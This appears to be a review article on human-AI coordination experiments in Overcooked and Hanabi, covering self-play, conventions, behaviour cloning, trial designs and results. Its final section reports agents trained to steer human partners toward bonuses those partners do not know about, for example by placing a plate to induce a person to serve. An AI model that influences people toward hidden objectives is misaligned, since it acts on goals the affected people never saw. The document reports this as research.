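# Human-AI teaming experiments in Overcooked and Hanabi

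## The two games and how the experiments work

In human-AI teaming experiments in games, a person and a computer program play on the same side and share one score. Most of the work covered here uses Overcooked or Hanabi. Overcooked is a 2016 video game in which players run a kitchen together. Hanabi, which won the Spiel des Jahres in 2013, is a card game in which players build stacks of cards without seeing their own hands. In both, a good result depends on how well the partners coordinate. Overcooked in particular has become a standard test. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use it to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

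The experiments differ mainly in how researchers made the computer partner. Some partners learned by playing with copies of themselves, and others by playing with imitations of people or with a varied group of artificial partners. A few learned from large datasets of human games. Researchers then measured how many points the mixed team scored and asked the human players what they thought of the partner. In Overcooked, people often like the partner that scores well, but in Hanabi, the scores and the players' opinions often don't match.

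### Overcooked

The research version of Overcooked is much simpler than the commercial game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built it as a small grid with two chefs and three kinds of object: onions, dishes and soups. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery earns both players the same 20-point reward, whoever carried the dish. At every time step, a chef takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact". Interacting has different effects depending on the square the chef is facing, such as picking up an onion at a dispenser or dropping it in a pot. The team has an unlimited supply of onions and dishes but limited time.

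A kitchen map is called a layout. Carroll and colleagues designed five, and researchers were still testing on the same five in late 2026.

| Layout | The kitchen | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared room | The chefs easily collide or block each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate work areas, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving | Each chef should take the job that suits that side |
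| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop, with work to do in opposite corners | Both chefs have to travel round the same way |
| Forced Coordination | A divided kitchen in which neither chef can reach everything | Neither can serve a soup alone, so they must pass things across |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a counter | Carrying onions round works, but passing them over the counter is quicker and less obvious |

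Some of these problems are about movement and some about strategy. Carroll and colleagues give an example of a strategic problem from Asymmetric Advantages. One pot holds a finished soup and another still needs onions. The person is better placed to fill pots and the computer partner is better placed to serve, so the efficient plan is for the person to fetch an onion while the partner fetches a dish. But the person is standing near the dishes and is about to pick one up. A partner that assumes the person plays perfectly will also go for a dish, and nobody fills the pot.

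### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game with no movement and no time limit. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players see their partner's hand but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

On each turn a player does one of three things:

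- Give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight hint tokens. A hint names one colour or one number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack, and completing a stack also recovers a token. If not, the card is lost and the team loses one of its three lives.

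The player then draws a replacement for any card played or discarded. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has taken one more turn after the deck runs out. Each card on a stack is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25.

Studies score lost Hanabi games differently. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, but many researchers let the team keep its points. The same average score, such as 15, can therefore reflect quite different play in two papers.

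Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: it starts with eight tokens and can usefully recover up to 17 by discarding and four by completing stacks. That is too few to tell players the colour and number of every card they need to play, so good players also infer their partners' intentions. For example, if a partner points out a single red card, they are probably mentioning it now because it can be played. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners reason like this in their first game. Because players look for intentions, every move conveys a message, even if the player did not intend one. A Hanabi player who misreads a hint may not find out until the team loses a life, whereas an Overcooked player can see the whole kitchen and watch a misunderstanding unfold.

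### Self-play, cross-play and conventions

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives points and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. It learns a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers call a program that acts on a policy an agent. In a cooperative game, an agent's score also depends on its partner, so a policy has no single score of its own. S(π, ρ) denotes the average score when an agent with policy π plays with a partner with policy ρ.

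In self-play the partner is a copy of the agent, and training raises S(π, π). The term also applies to testing, where an agent's self-play score is what it gets with its own copy. Cross-play tests the agent with a partner ρ it did not train with, and the score is S(π, ρ). That partner may be a person, an agent made by a different method, or an agent trained by the same method from a different random start. Some of these partners are harder to play with than others. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that one Hanabi agent averaged 23.0 points with agents made by its own method and 16.4 with a mixed pool.

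*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy game that shows why the two scores differ. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They earn a point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. If the levers are identical, the strangers can only guess, and they average 0.1 points. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Two sensible strangers should both choose it because it is the only one that stands out, whereas picking at random among the other nine would average about 0.11. Self-play never finds this answer, because two copies that learn together can settle on any of the nine better levers and earn the full point every time. When Hu and colleagues paired such agents with others from separate training runs, the pairs failed to coordinate.

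The settled choice of lever is a convention, an arbitrary shared habit that works only if both partners follow it. Going clockwise round Overcooked's Coordination Ring is also a convention. Going anticlockwise works just as well, but the chefs collide if they go in opposite directions. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found a self-play agent that hinted one particular colour to mean "discard your first card". An agent from a separate run of the same training took that hint to mean "play your second card". Agents trained this way averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other.

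A fixed habit doesn't have to hurt a team if the other partner can learn it. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) attributes people's good ratings of one Overcooked agent to its steady anticlockwise route. The same agent did worse with less capable artificial partners. People also have their own conventions, and experienced Hanabi players write guides to theirs.

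Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner from the first game, with no practice or agreement beforehand. Hu and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which both partners have prepared to meet a stranger and may have agreed on a training method, but not on the strategy it produces. Human players have not prepared this way. They also learn as they play, so a person's fifth game with an agent no longer tests zero-shot coordination, even if the agent's policy has not changed.

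### Why success at Go does not carry over

Self-play produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, although the programs had never played against a person in training. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why a cooperative game is different. In each tree, the AI moves left or right, the human then moves left or right, and the two moves together determine the payoff.

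In the competitive tree, the human wants the AI's payoff to be low. If the AI goes right, it gets 3 if the human then goes left and 7 if the human goes right. A competent human goes left, so the AI can count on 3, which is more than it can expect from going left itself. If the human goes right by mistake, the AI gets 7, more than it planned for.

In the other tree, both players try to maximize the same payoff. If the AI goes left and the human then goes right, both get 8, the best result in the tree, so an AI that assumes a perfect partner goes left. But if the human then goes left by mistake, both get 1, the worst result.

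The trees differ in whether the AI's planned payoff is a lower or an upper bound. Let u(a, b) be the AI's payoff when it plays a and the human plays b. In the competitive game, the AI chooses a to maximise the minimum of u(a, b) over all b, and no human reply can push the payoff below that minimum. In the shared game, an AI that assumes the best reply maximises the maximum over b instead. Any reply it did not plan for can only leave the payoff the same or lower it, and the plan sets no limit on how far it can fall.

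Two competent partners can fail even without making mistakes, because a game may have several equilibria, meaning sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Bard and colleagues point out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these are interchangeable. The players can take their strategies from different equilibria without changing what either receives, so a program that finds any equilibrium is guaranteed at least that payoff against any opponent. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. In Overcooked, both chefs going clockwise is an equilibrium, and so is both going anticlockwise, but one going each way is not. Some equilibria are also poor. In Hanabi, players have no reason to give useful hints if everyone ignores them, and no reason to pay attention to hints if none are useful.

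The video games Dota and Capture the Flag are apparent counterexamples, because teams mixing people with self-play agents did well in both. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the agents' individual ability may explain this, since a strong player can help a team in those games without coordinating closely. Their explanation is plausible but untested, and it is one reason to prefer games in which the score depends more on coordination.

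### How a trial runs

Most Overcooked trials are short and take place in a web browser. *NestRL* (2026) describes a fairly standard procedure with 25 people recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. They gave consent, answered demographic questions, read the instructions, practised, played trial rounds and then played the main rounds, with a questionnaire after each. The session took about 15 minutes. Hanabi takes longer to learn and to play. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* by Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), each person took between an hour and a half and two and a half hours to complete a familiarisation game, six further games and the surveys.

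The two games also tend to draw different players. Of 130 people who reported their background in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility*, 70 had never played Overcooked and only seven considered themselves experts. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Participants in the 2021 Siu trial tended to be more experienced, with 19 of 29 rating themselves above the middle of the scale. This difference matters when comparing the games, because results from newcomers show how an agent copes with hesitant and inefficient partners but not how it would fare with people who already have firm habits.

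#### One partner or several

In a between-subjects design, each person plays with only one kind of agent. Carroll and colleagues used this design with 60 people, who each played all five layouts with a single agent. What a person learns from one agent therefore can't affect their play with another. But the design compares different groups of people, whose abilities vary, and participants can't say which of two agents they preferred.

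A within-subjects design gives each person several agents. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, had 114 people play 20 Overcooked games with agents from every training method under comparison, and asked after every two games which partner they preferred. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 73 people six agents. Because each person's results are compared with their own results with other agents, differences in skill largely cancel out, and people can say directly which agent they prefer. However, people improve with practice, which favors whichever agent comes later. In the 2021 Siu trial, scores rose between the first set of three games and the second. Researchers usually address this by varying the order, either at random or by having each agent go first equally often.

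Hanabi scores also depend on luck, since some deals make a full score impossible. Hu and colleagues gave each deck to two different people, one playing with each agent, so that neither agent had easier cards. The later Siu trial had 241 participants and eight agents. There was too little time for everyone to play with all eight, so each person played with two chosen at random. This design allows average ratings to be compared across all eight agents, but each person's preference covers only one pair.

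A few trials include a human partner for comparison. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play two games of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two agents, varying whether the human partner came first or last. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), eight participants each played Overcooked with all the agents first and then with a human expert in the same room, so some of the expert's advantage could come from the participants' practice or the expert's presence.

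#### What participants know

Players who know that their partner is a program may behave differently. Carroll and colleagues told people they would play with AI agents, and found that many stopped cooking and experimented instead, for instance by blocking the agent to see what it would do. The researchers removed those games before the main analysis. This makes the remaining scores easier to interpret as attempts at teamwork, but it means the researchers had to judge who was cooperating. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) let people experiment first. Sixty volunteers played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, then tried for the highest score. By then they had already played with the agents, so the later scores do not measure how well people work with an unfamiliar partner.

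Another way to keep people on task is to pay them by results. In their 2025 trial, Siu and colleagues paid each participant a fixed five dollars plus one dollar for every point of their average score.

Most comparisons also hide which agent is which. Both Siu trials did so, and participants in the later one saw only a "first bot" and a "second bot". This stops an agent's reputation or training method from influencing the ratings, although participants still know that their partner is a machine. During play, Attig and colleagues also hid whether the partner was human, but they revealed it before the questionnaire. Knowing what the partner was therefore could not affect how people played, but it could still affect their ratings.

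#### How long they play

Overcooked games range from 200 time steps in the trial by Zhang and colleagues to 2,400 in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), with 400 a common choice. Step duration also varies. Strouse and colleagues ran 300 steps in a minute, while the 2,400-step games lasted four minutes, which is twice as fast. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without the length and speed of the game. *Adaptively Coordinating* used long games because its kitchen tasks took longer, because chance matters less over many deliveries, and because an agent that adjusts to its partner needs time to show it. A very short game comes closer to testing only how partners play when they first meet.

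In Hanabi, the corresponding choice is how many games people play with each agent. Hu and colleagues had people play one. In 2025, Siu and colleagues had people play four and discarded the first, which reduces the effect of early confusion but also removes the data on how people play with an agent they have just met.

#### What researchers record

Every trial records the team's score, which is objective and easy to compare within one trial but does not show what each partner contributed. Carroll and colleagues estimate that one person working alone in Cramped Room can earn about 220 points in 1,200 steps, so a team can reach a respectable total even if one partner contributes little.

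Records of behaviour fill some of that gap. Strouse and colleagues logged how much each player moved and which pots they used. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a trial that counted the person's and the AI's deliveries separately. It found that people gradually did more of the serving while the team's total stayed level. In the later Siu trial, players could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable, so each complaint was tied to a particular move.

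Researchers use questionnaires to learn what game logs don't record, which is whether people trusted the partner, understood its intentions, found the work fluent or would choose it again. If people rate the partner after every game, researchers can match each rating to that game's events. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), 30 people each played three layouts with an agent before rating it once, so a low rating could reflect one layout that went badly or a mild dislike of all three. Some of those participants also played in teams of two people and one AI, where their rating of the team covered the other person as well as the AI.

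## Self-play agents and agents trained with an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked to test the claim that if an agent cooperates badly with people because it has only ever played with copies of itself, then training it with even a crude model of a person should help. They recorded people playing together, fitted a model to the recordings and trained an agent to play with that model. Then they compared this agent with others trained without human data.

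### Cloning a human player

The researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of people in games of about 1,200 time steps. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone. This left 12 to 17 games per layout. Each game yields one record per chef, so every layout had about 36,000 examples of a person choosing an action.

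Behaviour cloning treats these examples as a classification problem. The model receives a description of the situation s and gives a probability for each of the six possible actions. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the action the person took in situation sᵢ, and N is the number of examples. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the actions people took. It doesn't depend on the points scored, so a clone learns people's pauses and detours along with their skill.

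Because 36,000 examples are few for a neural network, Carroll and colleagues gave the clone 64 hand-designed features instead of the full grid. These features build in a good deal of knowledge about what matters in a kitchen. Most give the distance and direction to the other chef, the nearest onion, dish and soup, the dispensers, the serving area, and the nearest pot at each stage from empty to ready. The rest include which way the chef is facing and whether there is an empty counter beside it.

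Even so, the clones sometimes got stuck. Two of them might repeatedly walk into each other, for example. The researchers added a rule by hand that makes a clone take a random action if it has been in the same position for three or more time steps.

They also divided each layout's games at random into two halves and trained separate clones on each half. One clone became the training partner, and the other became the human proxy, which stood in for a person during testing. Without this split, an agent could score well just by exploiting the quirks of the model it had trained with. The split is only a partial safeguard, because the two clones are likely to make many of the same mistakes. They have the same features, network design and learning method, and they learned from people in the same pool.

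### Training an agent with the clone

Once they had a clone, the researchers could treat the problem as ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. They froze the clone's policy ρ and made its moves part of the environment, like the cooking time of a soup. Training then searches for the best response to the clone, the policy π that maximises S(π, ρ), though in practice it finds a good policy and not necessarily the best one. An agent trained this way is a best response to a cloned human, or BR-BC. Carroll and colleagues call it PPO_BC, after proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm they used.

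Training the agent with the clone from the start worked badly in most layouts. A competent clone can deliver soups by itself, so the agent collected points while doing very little and never learned to cook. The researchers therefore started the agent in self-play and gradually shifted it to playing with the clone. In Cramped Room, the agent played only with itself for the first 500,000 time steps. The share of games with the clone then rose steadily, reaching 100% at 3 million steps. Forced Coordination didn't need this gradual shift because neither chef can earn points there unless both work.

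Early in training, all the learning agents also received small rewards for useful steps such as putting an onion in a pot. The researchers phased these out, so that by the end only delivered soups earned a reward.

### Results with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues first paired each agent with the human proxy for games of 400 time steps. The agents included a self-play agent, the clone itself, and an agent from population-based training. In their version of population-based training, three agents trained with one another, and an altered copy of the best periodically replaced the worst.

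The self-play and population-based agents scored very well when paired with agents of the same type. When paired with the human proxy, their scores dropped so far that they struggled to match the plain behavior-cloned agent. BR-BC scored clearly higher with the proxy than the self-play, population-based and behavior-cloned agents.

The proxy is a weaker player than a self-play agent, so any team that includes it will lose some points. To estimate how many, the researchers trained another agent directly with the proxy. That agent's score is roughly what a well-prepared partner can achieve with the proxy. It was lower than what two self-play agents earned together, so the proxy's weakness accounts for part of the drop. But self-play agents paired with the proxy scored well below that agent, and BR-BC came closer to its score.

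A second experiment replaced learning with planning. In two layouts, a planner computed a near-optimal joint plan for both chefs, made its own first move, observed the partner's move and planned again. Two planners outscored two self-play agents, but a planner paired with the proxy did far worse. Much of the loss seemed to occur because the plan required a partner who moves without delay, and human play is much slower.

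The planner's score recovered when it planned with the proxy's exact policy. But when it planned with the training clone's policy and was paired with the proxy, the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. Nothing broke the loop because the researchers had removed all randomness from the players to make the planning feasible. A slightly wrong model of the partner can therefore do more harm than good if the agent relies on it completely.

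### Results with people

In the trial with 60 people, each person's partner was a self-play agent, a population-based agent or BR-BC. The type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, BR-BC scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-based agent (p < .01).

The result is less secure than those figures suggest. The second number in brackets, 224, reflects the number of games, not people. Each person played several games, and games by the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than 224 independent results would be. The outcome also depends slightly on which games are included. When Carroll and colleagues included the games they had removed because people were experimenting on the agent, BR-BC still beat population-based training (p < .01), but its lead over self-play fell just short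 of significance (p = .06).

BR-BC's advantage also varied by layout. It led in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, and roughly equalled the better of the other two agents in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In some cases a person paired with BR-BC outscored two people playing together, which a plain clone would be unlikely to do because it only imitates how such pairs play.

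#### Why the gap was smaller than in simulation

BR-BC had a smaller advantage with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because people soon learn a rigid partner's habits and work around them, while the proxy keeps making the same mistake. Self-play agents have the most rigid habits, so they gain the most from a partner who adapts.

The simulation also favoured BR-BC, because the clone it trained with is more like the proxy than like any real person. After the trial, the researchers improved the training settings and reran the simulations but not the trial, so the two tests did not use exactly the same agents. The size of the gap between the simulated and real results is therefore only a rough guide to how much people's adaptation matters.

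### What went wrong in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues also describe how the agents behaved, though they present these observations as speculative. In Asymmetric Advantages, people used both pots, but the self-play agents used only the top one. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. BR-BC used either pot, depending on the situation.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-based agents usually circled in one fixed direction for a given part of the job, whereas people had no such preference. When the two met head-on, the agent kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. BR-BC was more flexible, though not always. When carrying onions, it tended to go whichever way the person was going, but when carrying a dish to a finished soup, it took the shorter route even if someone was in the way.

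In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-based agents always moved right and then down to the serving area after picking up a soup, even when a person in the top right corner was blocking that route and the other route was free. Players learned to stay clear. The team then delivered its soups and the score recovered, but only because the person had done all the adapting, so a respectable score can hide a self-play agent's failure to adapt.

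### Where the clone falls short

A clone is trained only on situations that came up when people played with people. Once a game moves away from those situations, the clone's predictions become unreliable, and each poor move can take the game further from anything in the data. Reinforcement learning makes this worse. The agent tries many unusual ways of playing, and if the clone's reaction to one of them happens to earn points, training reinforces it. The agent may come to depend on a reaction that no person would have. Carroll and colleagues propose a remedy from other work on imitation, which is to have people play with the current agent, add those games to the data and retrain the clone.

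The clone also doesn't learn during a game. It chooses its next action from the current situation alone, so it responds to a partner who has blocked it five times as it would to a new one. BR-BC therefore never trains with a partner that adapts to it, and can't learn, for instance, that being consistent is useful because people will come to rely on it.

In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones were weak even in normal play. Two clones together scored much less than an average pair of people, while in the other three layouts most pairs of clones matched the human average. Both layouts reward passing things over a counter, so if one chef fails to pick up what the other puts down, the work stalls or slows. An agent that trains with such a clone learns to play with a partner much less capable than the people it will meet. That probably explains why BR-BC had no clear advantage in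 these two layouts.

### Unseen situations or different conventions

Carroll and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that BR-BC did better only because it encountered a wider range of situations in training. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so perhaps any erratic partner would have worked as well. But they argue that population-based training should also expose agents to more variety, and it didn't help. Planners can calculate a move in any situation, and they also did badly with the proxy.

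Neither argument is very strong. Three agents that learn together may not provide much variety. The planner struggled largely because it assumed a faster partner, which is a different problem from not knowing how to act in an unfamiliar situation. The researchers concede that reinforcement learning over a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost points.

#### Testing agents on awkward moments

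Three of the same researchers returned to the question in Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. They borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check a program on specific difficult inputs. Each test places an agent in a situation with an obvious right answer. If someone has left a soup on the counter, the agent should deliver it. If the partner is carrying a soup and the agent is in the way, the agent should move. If the partner has stopped playing, the agent should take over the work.

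No agent trained by reinforcement learning, including those trained with clones, scored above 65% on the tests. Higher scores were possible, since a hand-built model that plans its own tasks passed 86% of the tests about unusual situations and 95% of those about unusual partners.

Knott and colleagues then started training games from moments in recorded human games, so that agents would practise from positions people reach. Agents trained this way passed more of the unit tests. But in full games with 20 human models held back for testing, their average score stayed the same if they had trained with clones and fell if they had trained with the hand-built model. So lack of exposure to unusual situations is a weakness, but correcting it did not make these agents better partners on average. Full games may not reach them often enough for the improvement to show.

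#### OvercookedV2

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that most failures in the original game come from situations the agents had not seen in training, which is the opposite of Carroll and colleagues' view. They first played with the agents that Carroll's team had put online. Even in Cramped Room, leaving plates on several counters stopped the agents from making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. The agents trained with human data had this problem too.

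A toy game shows how such a failure can look like a clash of conventions. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb depending on the animal, and Bob has to name the animal from the bulb. They don't need to agree on a convention, because whether the bulb is odd or even always identifies the animal. But Alice and Bob agents that learned together failed with partners from other training runs, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice usually lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner.

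In the main experiment, Gessler and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the five Overcooked layouts, training ten self-play agents on each. At intervals they paired the agents with each other, recorded the games and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then went back to self-play, starting its games from those saved situations. This let it practise in positions that a stranger might lead it into without training with the stranger. The total amount of training was the same as for ordinary self-play.

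| Layout | Ordinary self-play, with its own copy | Ordinary self-play, with other runs | Varied starts, with its own copy | Varied starts, with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

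Varied starting states more than doubled cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unseen situations explain most of the original gap, and that the old layouts are therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Agents trained with varied starts still scored 71 points less with strangers than with themselves in Coordination Ring, and 44 points less in Counter Circuit. Coordination Ring is also the layout where the direction of travel is most obviously a convention. An agent can learn to recover after a collision by practicing from unusual positions, but this doesn't teach it which way its next partner will go. The two explanations also overlap, because partners with different habits are one of the main reasons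 an agent ends up in a situation it has never seen.

The experiment is also limited because all the partners were artificial. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents from separate runs worked together almost perfectly. Yet in the trial by Carroll and colleagues, BR-BC did better with people than self-play did in both layouts. Agents trained by the same method can coordinate well with each other and still be badly prepared for someone who hesitates, wanders or fills the other pot. Unseen situations could also explain this, but they would have to be situations that other self-play agents don't produce.

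Zhang and colleagues provide more recent evidence that self-play agents keep different conventions even when each has trained across a large number of kitchens. In Counter Circuit, when holding an onion below the right-hand pot and facing left, some agents kept walking left while others turned to the pot. Another agent, trained with a group of such partners, scored higher in the original layouts than agents trained on varied kitchens alone. It also learned to predict what would happen next, so the varied partners may not explain the whole improvement.

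Together, the results suggest that unseen situations cause a large part of the failures in the original layouts and that conventions cause most of the rest. They don't show whether a clone helps because it resembles people or because it is erratic. A direct test would train one agent with a clone and another with an equally erratic partner that doesn't resemble a person, and then have people play with both, but none of these studies did that. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a varied set of artificial partners, is also relevant to this question because it uses no human data.

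#### Kitchens that require communication

Gessler and colleagues also designed new layouts in which experience of many situations would not be enough to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner. The chefs see only part of the kitchen, and there are several recipes. In some layouts, only one chef can see which recipe to cook and has to convey it to the other. Self-play agents invented private codes that unfamiliar partners couldn't read, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. In one layout where the players have to work out a code during the game, agents trained with varied starts averaged 161 points with their own copies and −55 with others. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. The other methods they tried also did badly with unfamiliar partners.

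That benchmark has since become much easier. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had large language models write the policy as a program, test the program with a copy of itself and revise it. These programs had the best cross-play scores on all six new layouts. In the layout just described, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 points with copies of themselves and 172 with programs from separate runs. The partners were again artificial, so the result shows that independently written programs can coordinate in these kitchens, but not how well they would work with people.

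### Better models of people

Training an agent with even a crude imitation of people helps, and Carroll and colleagues expected that a better imitation might help more. Several later projects have tried to build one.

Knott and colleagues took the most hands-on approach with the planning model mentioned above, which lists the jobs to be done, picks one and moves towards it. Adjustable settings control how far ahead it plans, how often it pauses and whether it takes its partner's plans into account. Because it doesn't rely on recorded examples, it behaves sensibly in situations that never came up in human games. Agents trained with it handled unusual situations better than those trained with a clone, but this advantage disappeared when both also practised from positions in human games. On the other measures, including the average score, agents trained with the planning model did no better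 and sometimes worse.

#### Starting from a good player

In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) keep behaviour cloning but change its starting point. A neural network normally begins with random parameters, which amounts to assuming that people act at random, but people are usually much closer to playing well. So the researchers first trained an agent in self-play across a huge range of small kitchens, then fine-tuned the same network on human data. Since the network could already make soup, it only had to learn from the human data how people differ from an expert.

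The test was harder than the original because a single model had to work in many kitchens and received the full grid instead of hand-made features. Two copies of an ordinary clone did not deliver a single soup in any of the five test kitchens. The fine-tuned clones could deliver soups, and their scores were much closer to those of the player they imitated.

But the two kinds of clone had almost the same cross-entropy loss. The player they imitated waited on about 55% of time steps, so a model could achieve a low loss mainly by predicting waiting. A model that ignores the kitchen and always gives waiting a probability of 0.55 and each of the other five actions 0.09 would have a loss of about 1.41, compared with 1.79 for guessing uniformly among the six actions. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a clone is a realistic partner.

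Agents trained with a better clone performed better. A best response to the ordinary clone did worse than plain self-play, while a best response to a fine-tuned clone had the highest score in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by a slim margin. Training with a clone therefore helps only if the clone is good enough, which qualifies the original finding by Carroll and colleagues, whose clone depended on the 64 features. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the "person" whom Yang and colleagues imitated and tested with was a computer model, with settings partly fitted to human data.

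#### Assuming that people are consistent

People who go around an obstacle to the right tend to do so again. A clone that sees only the current situation cannot account for this habit. If half the people in the data go left and half go right, it assigns each direction a 50% chance every time, however often its current partner has gone right.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, build consistency into the model. A common assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that people are more likely to choose a course of action the more points it earns, with some random error at each step. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same idea to whole policies:

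P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the average number of points that policy π earns, and a larger β means that people play closer to the best policy. Before the game, the model gives every policy some probability, and better policies more. As the person acts, it raises the probability of policies that would have acted the same way. After someone has made the same inefficient detour several times, the model predicts it again. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality treats each error as independent, so it keeps predicting the efficient route.

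Laidlaw and Dragan tested a model that requires no recorded human games, although it must be given the person's goal. On the human games from Carroll's study, in three layouts, it predicted people's actions nearly as well as a model trained to imitate people in other games from the same layouts. Self-play agents and ordinary Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing.

Agents trained with the new model as their partner worked better with a human proxy than those trained with ordinary Boltzmann rationality, and nearly as well as BR-BC. Giving these agents a memory of the partner's earlier moves made little difference to their teamwork, even though knowing a partner's habits had improved the model's predictions. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are harder to train.

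#### Adding inner speech

Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, address how different people act differently in the same situation. They showed recordings of play to a model that handles images and text, and asked it to write the thoughts that might lie behind each one. A second model learned to generate similar "inner speech" from recent events, and a clone chose its actions from the inner speech and the current situation. With a human proxy, this clone averaged 151.8 points in Cramped Room, compared with 115.8 for the same kind of clone without inner speech. In Asymmetric Advantages, the scores were 227.6 and 215.8.

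These scores show that the clone is a more effective partner for the proxy, but they alone don't show that it plays more like a person, because a self-play agent can also score well without resembling one. All this work on better models has the same difficulty, because the researchers judged the agents and clones by how they played with other models of people, which may have the faults that the new methods are meant to fix.

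### Learning to influence people from recorded games

BR-BC treats the person's policy as fixed and fits the agent around it. But people adapt to their partners, and an agent could use that. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to do so at the University of California, Berkeley, without building a clone or a simulator. Like behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed set of recorded games, but it also uses the points that followed people's actions to work out which actions were worth taking.

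The agent learns a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the points still to come after action a in situation s. For actions that nobody took in the recordings, this estimate can be far too high, and the agent has no chance to try them and find out. Hong and colleagues used a method called conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training:

α × (average of log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) for the recorded actions)

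The first term is large when any action in a situation has a high estimate, and the second is large when the actions people took do. Reducing the difference between them pushes down the estimates for actions without evidence. This guards against one problem with BR-BC, which is that training can reward moves that work only because the clone is wrong.

#### A plate in the right place

The first experiment used 25 recorded games between people, who played normally in 20 of them. In the other five, one player earned a small bonus for moving ingredients onto counters, without the partner knowing. The researchers then changed the rules for the agent. In one task, based on Asymmetric Advantages, a soup was worth double if the human partner delivered it. In another, based on Forced Coordination, soups made only of tomatoes were worth double. The human partners did not know about either bonus.

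The agent in the first task learned to put a plate on the counter near the person and then fetch ingredients. In one game, the person dropped their onion, took the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used a plate this way, but some players had put one down by mistake, and others had picked up one that happened to be nearby. In what researchers call stitching, the estimates of future points link these two events, because leaving a plate near someone creates a situation that was followed by a delivery in other games.

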